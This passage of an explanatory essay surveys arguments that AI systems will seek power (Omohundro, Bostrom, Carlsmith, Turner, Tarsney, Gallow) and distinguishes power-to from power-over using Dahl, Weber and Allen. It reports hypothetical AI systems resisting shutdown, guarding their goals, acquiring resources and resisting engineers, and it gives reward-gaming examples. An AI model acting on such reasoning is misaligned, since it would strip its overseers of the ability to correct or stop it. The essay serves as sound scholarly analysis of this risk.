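# Power over others and power to achieve goals in arguments about AI risk

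## The argument that AI systems will seek power

Some philosophers and computer scientists fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning global devastation or a threat to humanity's existence, autonomy or potential. According to one of the best-known arguments for this fear, future AI systems will pursue goals, and power helps with almost any goal. Capable systems will therefore tend to seek power whatever their goals are, and people will lose power as a result. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, calls this the Problem of Power-Seeking and distinguishes it from human error and malicious misuse, because the trouble would come from the systems' own pursuit of their goals.

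The argument starts from an observation about means and ends that is much older than computers.

### Means that serve many ends

A woman buys a train ticket to see her brother in another city. Seeing him is a final goal, meaning that she wants it for its own sake. Having the ticket is an instrumental goal, because she wants it only as a way to reach him. If he came to her home instead, she would have no use for it. Money is also a means, but it serves many more goals. She could have spent the same sum on cello lessons or a new roof, so a stranger who knew nothing about her final goals could still guess that she would prefer more money to less.

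In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. He argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot, and he explains its behaviour in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it ranks its actions by the chess they lead to, it will try to prevent a shutdown. It will protect its goal for a similar reason, just as an agent that loves books would do badly by its current standard if it let an arsonist turn it into one that burns them. The robot will also want more space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost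 all goals, and its love of chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro allows for exceptions. For instance, a system might give itself a taste for revenge and let others see it, to deter attackers.

The name "instrumental convergence", and the wording that most later writers start from, come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some instrumental values are convergent, he writes, in the sense that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

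- **Self-preservation:** an agent that is still around next year can go on working towards its goal, so even one that places no value on its own survival has some reason to survive.
- **Goal-content integrity:** an agent is more likely to serve its present final goals in the future if it still has them.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
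- **Technological perfection:** better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition:** matter, energy and computing power can feed almost any project.

Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive". People feel no urge to file their tax returns, but they file them because trouble with the tax office would interfere with much else that they want. A machine could pursue resources in the same way, without feeling an urge to.

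Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. If so, a very intelligent system would not necessarily outgrow a foolish goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a system could be very skilled at these even if its only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He argues that such a system would in many situations have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

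Giving a system a modest goal would not obviously stop it from seeking more resources. A system that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count and to check that check, as long as it had nothing better to do and could get the resources easily. Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than its reputation suggests. An agent with a reliable adviser may have little use for learning more itself. One that has no easy way to gather and use resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. His strongest claims, about unlimited acquisition, concern a single superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition.

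The thesis also joins two claims with the word "implying". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim about what would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim about what agents will in fact pursue. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even if AI systems did pursue power, a catastrophe would require them to pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish that they would.

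Bales and colleagues raise another concern about the thesis. They argue that it matters whether power would help real systems achieve the goals they come to have. Human intentions, technical limits and training will shape those goals, so a claim that is true of most possible goals might have little bearing on them. They make the same criticism of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, a critic of the thesis whose negative results assume that a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

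### From unintended goals to catastrophe

Omohundro and Bostrom describe a tendency, and concluding that it will lead to catastrophe requires further premises about what people will build and how well they will control it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

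1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring significant power in today's world, that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power would lead to.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
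4. Some deployed systems will run into situations in which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in unintended and damaging ways, at a total cost of, say, more than a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which is to say the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

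In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems seeking power at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He calls his estimate highly unstable. He mainly hoped to lay out the reasoning so that people could argue about it productively.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on what researchers call misalignment. A system is misaligned if it has goals that its designers did not intend, or behaves in ways that come from such goals. Misalignment is different from incompetence. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that trades shares to make money, misjudges a price and makes a loss. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what they wanted. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to one giving a poor presentation.

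Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which unintended goals can arise in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries a task repeatedly and developers adjust it according to a reward signal. First, the developers may reward the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded points, and the system learned to steer in circles to keep scoring points instead of winning the race. Second, the reward may be fine, but what the system learns may not suit new situations. A system that had to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters learned to pick up shields for protection, and it kept picking them up in places without monsters.

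Neither of these systems threatened anybody, and most misalignment would be limited in this way. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of them during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but only up to a point, and engineers can step in. The danger is greater if the system hacks into other computers to work out better ways of supplying its favoured town, or resists when the engineers try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith remarks that a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but the contamination does not actively resist the cleanup. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

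His own version of instrumental convergence links these cases. If a system of the kind in premise 1 is misaligned, and its misaligned behaviour involves strategic planning towards a faulty objective, one should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He regards this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, since training might produce planners that never consider plans involving unintended power-seeking. To him that looks like "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to keep overlooking steps that would serve its objective and that it is well placed to notice.

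Critics reply that plenty of intelligent people have no great desire for power. Carlsmith agrees but attributes this to their circumstances. Most people have ethical scruples and live under laws among others of roughly equal ability, so the downsides of a serious bid for power far outweigh the likely gains. Few will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This does not fully answer Thorstad's bank example, in which his restraint is supposed to hold even when the robbery is easy. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree largely about how much a capable system would care about anything that weighs against its gains.

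Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents in a given environment pursue many different objectives. He suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, an idea other researchers have turned into formal measures, and wonders whether "options-seeking" would be a less misleading label. He acknowledges that, on this definition, it is close to trivial that power is useful. The open questions are which things count as power in the real world and whether AI systems will seek them. He expects money, computing power, energy, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence to be useful, among other things. A machine alone on a deserted planet could have some of these, but not skilled labour or social influence, which require other people.

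### Two abilities with one name

Bales and colleagues imagine an AI system whose goal is to prove theorems and which spends money on research assistants or on computers that search for proofs. A human mathematician could do much the same if royalties from a textbook let her stop teaching for three years and rent computer time. She could then find proofs that were once out of her reach, so she would have gained power-to, an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect other people.

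Suppose the mathematician's employer prefers applied work, and could make her drop number theory for cryptography just by mentioning the renewal of her contract. He has power-over, the ability to make other people act, choose or want differently than they otherwise would. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a classic definition of this idea in 1957. The employer may have this power even if he can't prove a single theorem, while the mathematician with her royalties may have no say over what anyone else does.

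Carlsmith's premises begin with highly capable machines and end with people having lost nearly all their power. This raises the question of whether people lose any power when an AI system gains power-to, as the mathematician did. Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that writers on the subject have mostly tried to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, and have given much less attention to whether people would lose power as a result. He also objects that the simplest form of the argument switches between the two senses of power.

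Every useful improvement in an AI system adds to its power-to, so the question of whether such gains in themselves reduce people's power bears on nearly all AI development. People pay for a program that proves a theorem it could not prove last year, or proposes a drug that chemists had missed, because it can bring about more than it could before. If such gains reduce people's power simply by occurring, the only way to avoid the loss is to do without the theorem and the drug. If they do not, the danger depends on something further, such as how a system acquires its means or what it does with them, and developers who could control that would not have to limit the ability itself.

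## Power as the ability to bring about outcomes

Philosophers described power as an ability long before anyone worried about AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent good". Some of these means are natural, such as strength or eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, are instruments for getting more. Hobbes says that even people who would be content with moderate power keep seeking more, because they can't be sure of keeping the means to live well unless they add to them. He counts friends and servants as power because they are useful, but his definition doesn't require other people. A hermit with an axe has power in this sense because he can cut firewood for the winter. Elsewhere, though, Hobbes measures a man's power by how far it exceeds other people's.

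Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defines power as "the production of intended effects". He says that one person has more power than another with similar desires if the first achieves everything the second does and more. But if two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one succeeds only at painting while the other only becomes rich, Russell sees no way of telling which has more power. Both points have close counterparts in recent mathematical work on AI.

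In *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected to colleagues who treated all power as a relation between people. She pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, meaning "to be able". Power over someone takes at least two people, but a person can have the power to do something by herself.

Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), distinguishes an ability from its exercise and from the resources behind it. A pianist eating lunch still has the ability to play a sonata she knows, and a ruler may have a power for decades without using it. On this view, Russell's wording needs a small correction, because producing an effect is an exercise of power, and the power itself is the ability to produce that effect. Resources add to a person's abilities only if the person can use them. A million pounds can enable someone to build a house, but not if the bank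 has frozen the account. The money, computing power and infrastructure on Carlsmith's list are resources in this sense, and how much power-to they add depends on what their owner can do with them.

Morriss also distinguishes "ability", what someone could do in suitable conditions, from "ableness", what they can do in their actual conditions. A surgeon on a hiking holiday has the ability to remove an appendix but, without instruments or an operating theatre, lacks the ableness. Two copies of the same AI program have the same abilities, but a copy with internet access and a bank account can bring about far more than one without them. Power-to in the argument about AI is mostly ableness, since the argument concerns what systems could do in their actual conditions.

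### A formula for power-to

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a number. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world in such a model consists of a finite set of states. At each step the agent is in one state and chooses an action, and that action determines, perhaps with an element of chance, which state comes next. The power that an agent has in a state *s* is then:

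Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following.

- **R(s)** is the reward for being in state *s*. A reward function *R* gives every state such a number, and it stands for the agent's goal.
- **γ** (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the future counts. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its value, and if γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost fully.
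- **V\*(s)** is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can expect to collect from *s* onwards if it always acts in the best way for its goal.
- **E** is an average over many possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each of them is. It brings in the "range of goals".

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change the reward there. It multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to turn the total in V\* into an average reward per future step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

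Suppose an agent stands in front of *n* doors. Each leads to a different end state, where the agent then stays forever. The rewards of the end states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that picks a door with reward *r* collects *r* at every step from the next one on, for a discounted total of γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ). Its best choice is the door with the highest reward, *M*, so V\*(s) − R(s) = γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *M*.

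The agent's power is thus the average value of the highest of *n* random numbers. On a line from 0 to 1, *n* points placed at random make *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the highest point lies on average at n/(n + 1). With one door the agent's power is 0.5, with three it is 0.75, and with nine it is 0.9. The second door adds about 0.17 and the tenth less than 0.01. With a single door the agent has no control at all, so the 0.5 is what an average goal gets by luck, not half of full control.

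This calculation has no separate term for other people. If an environment contains them, the model treats them as part of the rule that determines which state follows which. In the video game Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues discuss, the ghosts that hunt the player belong to that rule, and the formula does not measure how well the ghosts are doing. An agent could have a power of 0.9 in an otherwise empty universe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a formal account of whether, when or why agents that seek power in this sense tend to disempower others. They conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone else, but present this as an extrapolation from their results.

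An older measure of power, empowerment, roughly counts an agent's options. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of situations the agent could observe *n* steps from now. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of *n* is arbitrary, and they give an environment in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether *n* is odd or even. Their own measure weighs options by how much they are worth to agents with different goals.

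The definition also relies on V\*, which assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Some sequence of movements would let anyone pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, the paper therefore defines a second version, in which the agent follows the best plan it knows of instead of the best plan there is. In the paper's example, an agent could reach five end states, but two of them each require finding one action among an astronomical number of useless ones. With rewards distributed as before, the agent's power is 0.5 if it knows nothing and acts at random, 0.75 once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, and about 0.83 with complete knowledge.

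The environment stays the same in this example, and the agent gains power-to only by learning. Many improvements in AI systems are of this kind. A program that proves a new theorem may have no more money or computers than its predecessor.

### More options and most goals

An agent's power in a state depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, the agent has the most power when it is switched off. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that holds for most goals, and a precise definition of "most".

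Suppose one agent is in a cell that it can never leave, and another is in one of two connected rooms and can stay where it is or move to the other. There are six ways to assign the rewards 5, 3 and 1 to the cell and the two rooms, one to each. In four of them, a room gets the 5, and the agent in the rooms has more power because it can go to the 5 and stay there. In the other two, the cell gets the 5, and the agent in the cell has more power.

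The theorem generalises this vote. Here, one state has at least as many options as another if the futures open to an agent in the first include a copy of those open to it in the second, with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever goals one starts with, the state with more options has more power than the other under at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states as it has less.

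The proof pairs each arrangement in which the cell is better with one in which the rooms are better, made by swapping the cell's reward with that of the room where the other agent stands. Each arrangement that favours the cell has a different partner, so arrangements that favour the cell cannot be the majority.

The theorem about which states give power does not establish what agents will do, but Turner and colleagues prove further results, under extra conditions on the environment, about which actions are best for most reward functions. They treat being switched off as a state that the agent can never leave, and conclude that an agent maximising its long-run average reward would avoid it under most reward functions. Such an agent playing Pac-Man would likewise avoid the "game over" screen under most reward functions, even though most of these functions have little to do with the game's usual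 score.

The action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be best. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action leading to less power is still the best one with probability 2/3, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour that adds only options the agent will never use.

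"Most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers do not choose AI systems' goals at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but they warn that it may be hard to specify a goal that does not reward harmful power-seeking. They also limit their theorems to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, conditions that real systems rarely meet. Thorstad disputes that the theorems support any conclusion about humanity losing power.

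### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that depends less on the details of reinforcement learning. His agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between, and end at one of at least three outcomes. They value these outcomes according to their final goals, whatever those are, and do not collect a reward at every step. At any point, an agent can choose among a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. Roughly, an agent is more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

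Tarsney then asks what an agent would do if nobody knew its goals. He calls this a random agent and makes three assumptions about its goals: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and it is not indifferent between all the outcomes. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it always picks the lottery whose outcomes it values most on average, and that it chooses at random between equally good options.

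This lets him distinguish three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one of which gives it more power according to some definition. Power in that sense is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take that path as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney tests four definitions of power.

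| Definition | A path gives more power than another if | Strongest convergence that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the other path's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | its lotteries surround the other path's on every side | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the inclusion test once the outcomes have exchanged labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | it meets the interiority test once the outcomes have exchanged labels | Strict |

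For example, a traveller whose tastes are unknown will end the week in Lisbon, Oslo or Rome. She can have either a fixed ticket to Lisbon or one that she may exchange for a ticket to Oslo. The exchangeable ticket gives her more power by inclusion, much as in Russell's first remark. She will choose it if she prefers Oslo to Lisbon, but if she prefers Lisbon, the two tickets are equally good and she might choose either. She is therefore more likely than not to choose the exchangeable ticket, but not certain to.

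Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose one airline offers a traveller a standby ticket with a one-in-three chance of going to each of three cities. Another offers the same ticket but lets her raise the chance of any city she names by ten percentage points, which lowers the chances of the other two. Any traveller who cares where she ends up will prefer the second airline. More money or computing power comes close to having this effect, because it raises the chance of success in almost any project.

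Both definitions require the more powerful path to include everything the other one offers, and few real choices meet this requirement. The permuted definitions drop it. By permuted inclusion, a ticket good for either Oslo or Rome gives more power than a ticket good only for Lisbon, even though it doesn't include Lisbon, because only the number of cities matters, not which ones they are. This fits the ordinary idea that a person's power should not depend on what she wants.

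This flexibility makes the prediction weaker. Suppose that one standby ticket carries a 1/2 chance of Lisbon, a 1/3 chance of Oslo and a 1/6 chance of Rome. A second ticket lets the traveller choose either a 1/3 chance of Lisbon and a 1/2 chance of Oslo, or a 1/6 chance of Lisbon and a 2/3 chance of Oslo, with Rome at 1/6 either way. The second ticket gives her more power by permuted inclusion, because swapping Lisbon and Oslo in the first ticket produces one of the second ticket's two options. But she will take the first ticket if she prefers Lisbon to Oslo and the second if she prefers Oslo. These preferences are equally likely, so the additional option gives no reason to expect her to choose the second ticket.

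Permuted interiority restores strict convergence, but a random agent may still turn down the option that gives it more power. Suppose a traveller cares only about going to Lisbon. One option gives her an 80 percent chance of going there. The other gives her wide control over the odds of going to Oslo or Rome, but never more than a 30 percent chance of Lisbon. She would choose the first option, even though the second gives her more power.

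### Whether the thesis is trivial

Carlsmith concedes that it is close to trivial, on his definition, that power is useful. Gallow turns this into an objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it would be useful to have. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena would also be useful if one had to give up nothing to have them, and nobody infers from this that superintelligent machines will dance the Macarena.

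Gallow thinks that defining power as having more options does not solve the problem, because it is then unclear whether power is always useful. A longer menu takes longer to read, and people may reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has picked. Having more options than one's neighbours can also cause resentment.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, but he emphasizes costs rather than scruples. Some people reply that acquiring resources and technology would cost a superintelligence little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

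Tarsney replies that the trivial kind of power is power relative to the agent's own ends. Inclusion and interiority don't depend on what the agent wants, so one can tell which of two paths gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. He admits that the proofs are elementary but thinks they have consequences worth knowing. If a path is better by interiority, any agent with preferences would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get onto it. If it is better by inclusion, some agents would. The willingness to take such a risk for power does not follow from the meaning of the word.

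The results also cover several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well, so survival gives it more power by inclusion. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so the information never takes a lottery away. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

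This answers the charge of triviality. The detour that Turner and colleagues found supports the same conclusion, since agents could not have reason to turn down power if seeking it were best by definition. The reply is weaker against Gallow's other complaints. Tarsney's agents spend no time or effort on choosing, so having more options never slows them down. If a larger set of options made the neighbours hostile, that would change the lotteries, and the path with more options would no longer include everything the other one offers. Tarsney's theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that case. Tarsney accepts that few real choices satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly, because most actions rule out some options.

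The two philosophers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Gallow also finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave it more choices later, but he does not think this is a bias towards power in any natural sense of the word. He also proves that when an agent chooses between two acts and has no further choices to make, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. On his account, an agent's ability to bring about outcomes later can bias its decision only if it will choose again.

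### Why there is no complete ranking

All four of Tarsney's definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can ensure that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations. This rules out one natural candidate, which scores each situation by the agent's average ability to bring about an event, taken over all possible events.

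Suppose there are ten possible destinations instead of three. On one path, the traveller can rule out any one city, and a fair draw then sends her to one of the other nine. On the other path, she can choose one city to have a 1/4 chance, and each of the other nine has a 1/12 chance.

Which path she prefers depends on how easily she is pleased. An easy-to-please traveller would be happy in nine of the cities and miserable in the tenth. Striking out the tenth guarantees her a good week, while favouring a city leaves a 1/12 chance of a bad one. A hard-to-please traveller would be happy in only one city. She has a 1/9 chance of getting there if she strikes out another city, and a 1/4 chance if she favours the one she likes. The easy-to-please traveller therefore prefers the power to prevent the worst outcome, and the hard-to-please traveller prefers the power to bring about the best. Tarsney's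 assumptions about random agents do not determine which kind of traveller is more common, so any ranking of one path above the other would make false predictions for some populations of agents, including populations that satisfy all his assumptions.

Turner and colleagues' formula can give every state a number only after someone has chosen how likely the different goals are. If the ten cities have independent rewards between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the formula gives about 0.57 for favouring one city and about 0.55 for striking one out. In a population of easy-to-please agents, the order would be reversed. Russell's example of the two artists, which uses no mathematics, raises much the same problem.

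### Absolute power

The disagreement between the two travellers never arises when the choice is between absolute power and something less. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An easy-to-please agent with this ability can avoid the one outcome it dislikes, and a hard-to-please agent can get the one it wants, so no situation could offer either of them more, whatever their goals. Several people could even have absolute power at the same time, as Tarsney's deferential friends do when they order a pizza.

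Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but a similar result holds for power just short of it, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in how attractive a situation is. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would therefore be in almost as good a position as one with absolute power. Most agents would be tempted by such a position unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt to gain it had very serious drawbacks.

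How much this helps to predict the behaviour of AI systems depends on how powerful they become and how much competition they face. If a system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, its designers should not be much reassured by their ignorance of its goals, because almost any goal would give it some reason to try. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent tending to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent would be to try when success was unlikely and failure would have serious consequences, but his results do not provide that probability. If future systems instead have many rivals, as powerful people do today, the most that any of them can hope for is a better position than it has now, and pursuing it would mean taking risks and giving up other things it might want. In that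 case, Tarsney thinks, knowing that power is useful may help rather little in predicting what they will do.

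## Power as getting others to do what they otherwise would not

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power as the chance that a person or group can carry out their own will in a social action "even against the resistance of others" who take part in it. His definition allows for opponents, whereas Tarsney's travellers have none and Turner and colleagues' formula treats other people as part of the surroundings. According to Who Rules America, a website about power in society, sociologists strongly favour Weber's definition.

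Because of the word "even", Weber's definition doesn't require anyone to resist. A landlord who wants to raise the rent has power in this sense if he would succeed despite his tenants' objections, whether or not any of them actually object. The definition also leaves open how he would succeed. He might persuade the tenants, or change the locks while they are out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* groups Weber with Hobbes because both define power by what particular actors do or are able to do.

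In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl argues that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. Their compliance does not show that he has power over them, since they would have kept to the right anyway. But a police officer has power over drivers if they turn on the officer's orders at a junction where most traffic goes straight on. Critics later objected that this definition overlooks the power of people who control which questions come up for decision or shape what others want.

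Dahl thinks that saying only that the President of the United States has power over Congress tells us little. A fuller statement would give the base of the President's power, which is the resources he can draw on, such as his veto, his popularity with voters and the jobs he can hand out. It would also give the means, such as threats or promises, by which he uses those resources. The scope of his power is the set of responses he can get, and its amount is how likely they are. For instance, there might be a nine in ten chance that the Senate will not override his veto if he promises a judgeship to five key senators. The base does nothing by itself, much like the resources that Morriss distinguishes from abilities.

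### Measuring power over people

Dahl measures the amount of power by comparing two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Here *w* is something A might do, *x* is a response B might give, and *M* stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Dahl's example is a student named Jones, who has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, *M* is zero, and Dahl has no power over Jones's holiday reading by that means. If Dahl instead threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, *M* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

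The same calculation works for an AI system. Suppose an editor is preparing a magazine article with an AI assistant's help. The chance that she cuts a passage is 0.2 if the assistant makes no comment and 0.7 if it recommends the cut, so *M* is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The base of the assistant's power is the editor's trust in its judgement, the means is its comment, and the scope is whether she cuts the passage. The assistant may have no power over which photograph she puts on the cover.

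In a hundred cases like this one, the editor would make the cut about 70 times with the assistant's recommendation and 20 times without it. Someone who knew only the first number would overestimate the assistant's power, because it includes cuts she would have made anyway.

Suppose the assistant can also lower the chance of a cut from 0.2 to 0.1 by recommending that she keep the passage. Dahl adds the two effects together for senators who can work either for or against a bill. By the same method, the assistant's power over the cut is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the difference between 0.7 and 0.1.

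These numbers are hard to get for real people. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate's decisions about foreign policy and taxes between 1946 and 1954. They had records of the votes but not of how each senator had tried to win the others over beforehand, so they had to use his vote as a sign of those efforts. This led to what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator who does nothing beforehand and always votes with the side he expects to win would look very influential without having changed anybody's mind.

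If an editor's decisions match an AI assistant's recommendations 95 percent of the time, the assistant may have great power over her, or it may just be good at predicting what she will do. Unlike the researchers who studied power in the Senate, the assistant's developers could find out by withholding its recommendations in a random half of cases and comparing how often her decisions match them in each half.

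Dahl also looks at who acts first. He describes a company whose president announces every new policy and at once gets the top officials to comply, but each policy turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. An AI system that drafts an executive's decisions could be in the sales head's position, even if the executive signs every one.

Comparing the power of two actors is harder still. Dahl compares his own power to get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, when they would rather leave town, with the New Haven police's power to stop about half the students who park near his office from staying too long. He sees no way to tell which is greater, because the people and the responses differ and no common scale combines them with the probabilities. It would also be unclear which of two AI systems had more power if one slightly changed where millions of people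 eat lunch and the other could reliably get one general to move his troops. The strictest comparison of scope ranks A above B only if A can get every response that B can and at least one more. Tarsney's definition of power by inclusion has the same form, and both leave most pairs unranked.

Dahl deliberately limits power to a relation between human beings, so applying his definition to AI systems extends it. The extension is easy for A, since the calculation is the same whether a professor or a program does *w*, but B must be someone who can respond.

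### Unintended influence and honest advice

A navigation app detects congestion on a main road and directs drivers down a quiet residential street. If 5 percent would have taken that street without the app and 65 percent take it with the app, *M* is 0.6. But the app has no goal for the street, and its developers may not know the street exists. This would not count as power under Russell's definition or Weber's, because nobody is trying to bring about the extra traffic there.

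Dahl's measure does not depend on what A intends. Suppose that whenever a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would have stayed at home if his father had said nothing. The father's power to keep him at home is then 0 − 1 = −1. Dahl calls this negative power and admits that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. The father could use it by asking the boy to go swimming, but only if he had noticed the pattern.

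Power-seeking means acting in order to gain or keep power. An app that redirects thousands of drivers as a by-product of saving them time has power over them by Dahl's measure, but it has not sought that power. Evidence that an AI system changes people's behaviour, however large the change, is therefore not enough to show that the system is seeking power over them.

Honest persuasion also counts as power under this definition. If the assistant points out a factual error in the passage, and the editor checks it and makes the cut, *M* is 0.5, just as it would be if the assistant had lied to her with the same effect. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in the paper, though he accepts that they need to be distinguished for many other purposes.

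His notion of scope can capture part of the difference. Suppose the assistant sometimes recommends cutting sound passages as well as faulty ones. One editor always checks its reasons, so its recommendation raises the chance of a cut from 0.2 to 0.7 if the passage is faulty but leaves it at 0.2 if the passage is sound. Another editor trusts the assistant completely, so the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in both cases. The assistant therefore has a power of 0.5 over both editors when the passage is faulty, but only over the second when it is sound. It can change the first editor's decision only when it is right, unless it can invent errors convincing enough to fool her.

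### The honourable coach

Even deliberate and extensive power-over can be good for the people under it. The philosopher Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable basketball coach. He decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to this, and he uses his power to hone their skills, help them bond, and promote their careers and wellbeing. Bales thinks it would be a mistake to say he disempowers them. If the training works, the players can do things they couldn't do before, so the coach's power over them has increased their power-to. Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998) criticises feminist accounts of power for emphasising either domination or empowerment at the expense of the other.

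Bales therefore counts power-over as domination only when it is illegitimate, and he treats domination as one way of being disempowered. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he discusses two suggestions from Allen's work. On the first, A dominates B unless A exercises the power for B's benefit. On the second, A does not dominate B as long as B in fact benefits.

These views differ on an AI system that seeks more computing power and pays people well to build data centres. The workers may be glad of the jobs, but the system does not hire them for their sake. This is domination only on the first view, which Bales favours. Bales adds that the harm of domination has to be weighed against the benefits. One difficulty with this view is that few human employers hire people for the workers' sake either. If all those employers dominate their staff, an AI employer would be doing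 nothing unusual, and calling it domination would tell us little about the danger.

### Domination by an agent that never interferes

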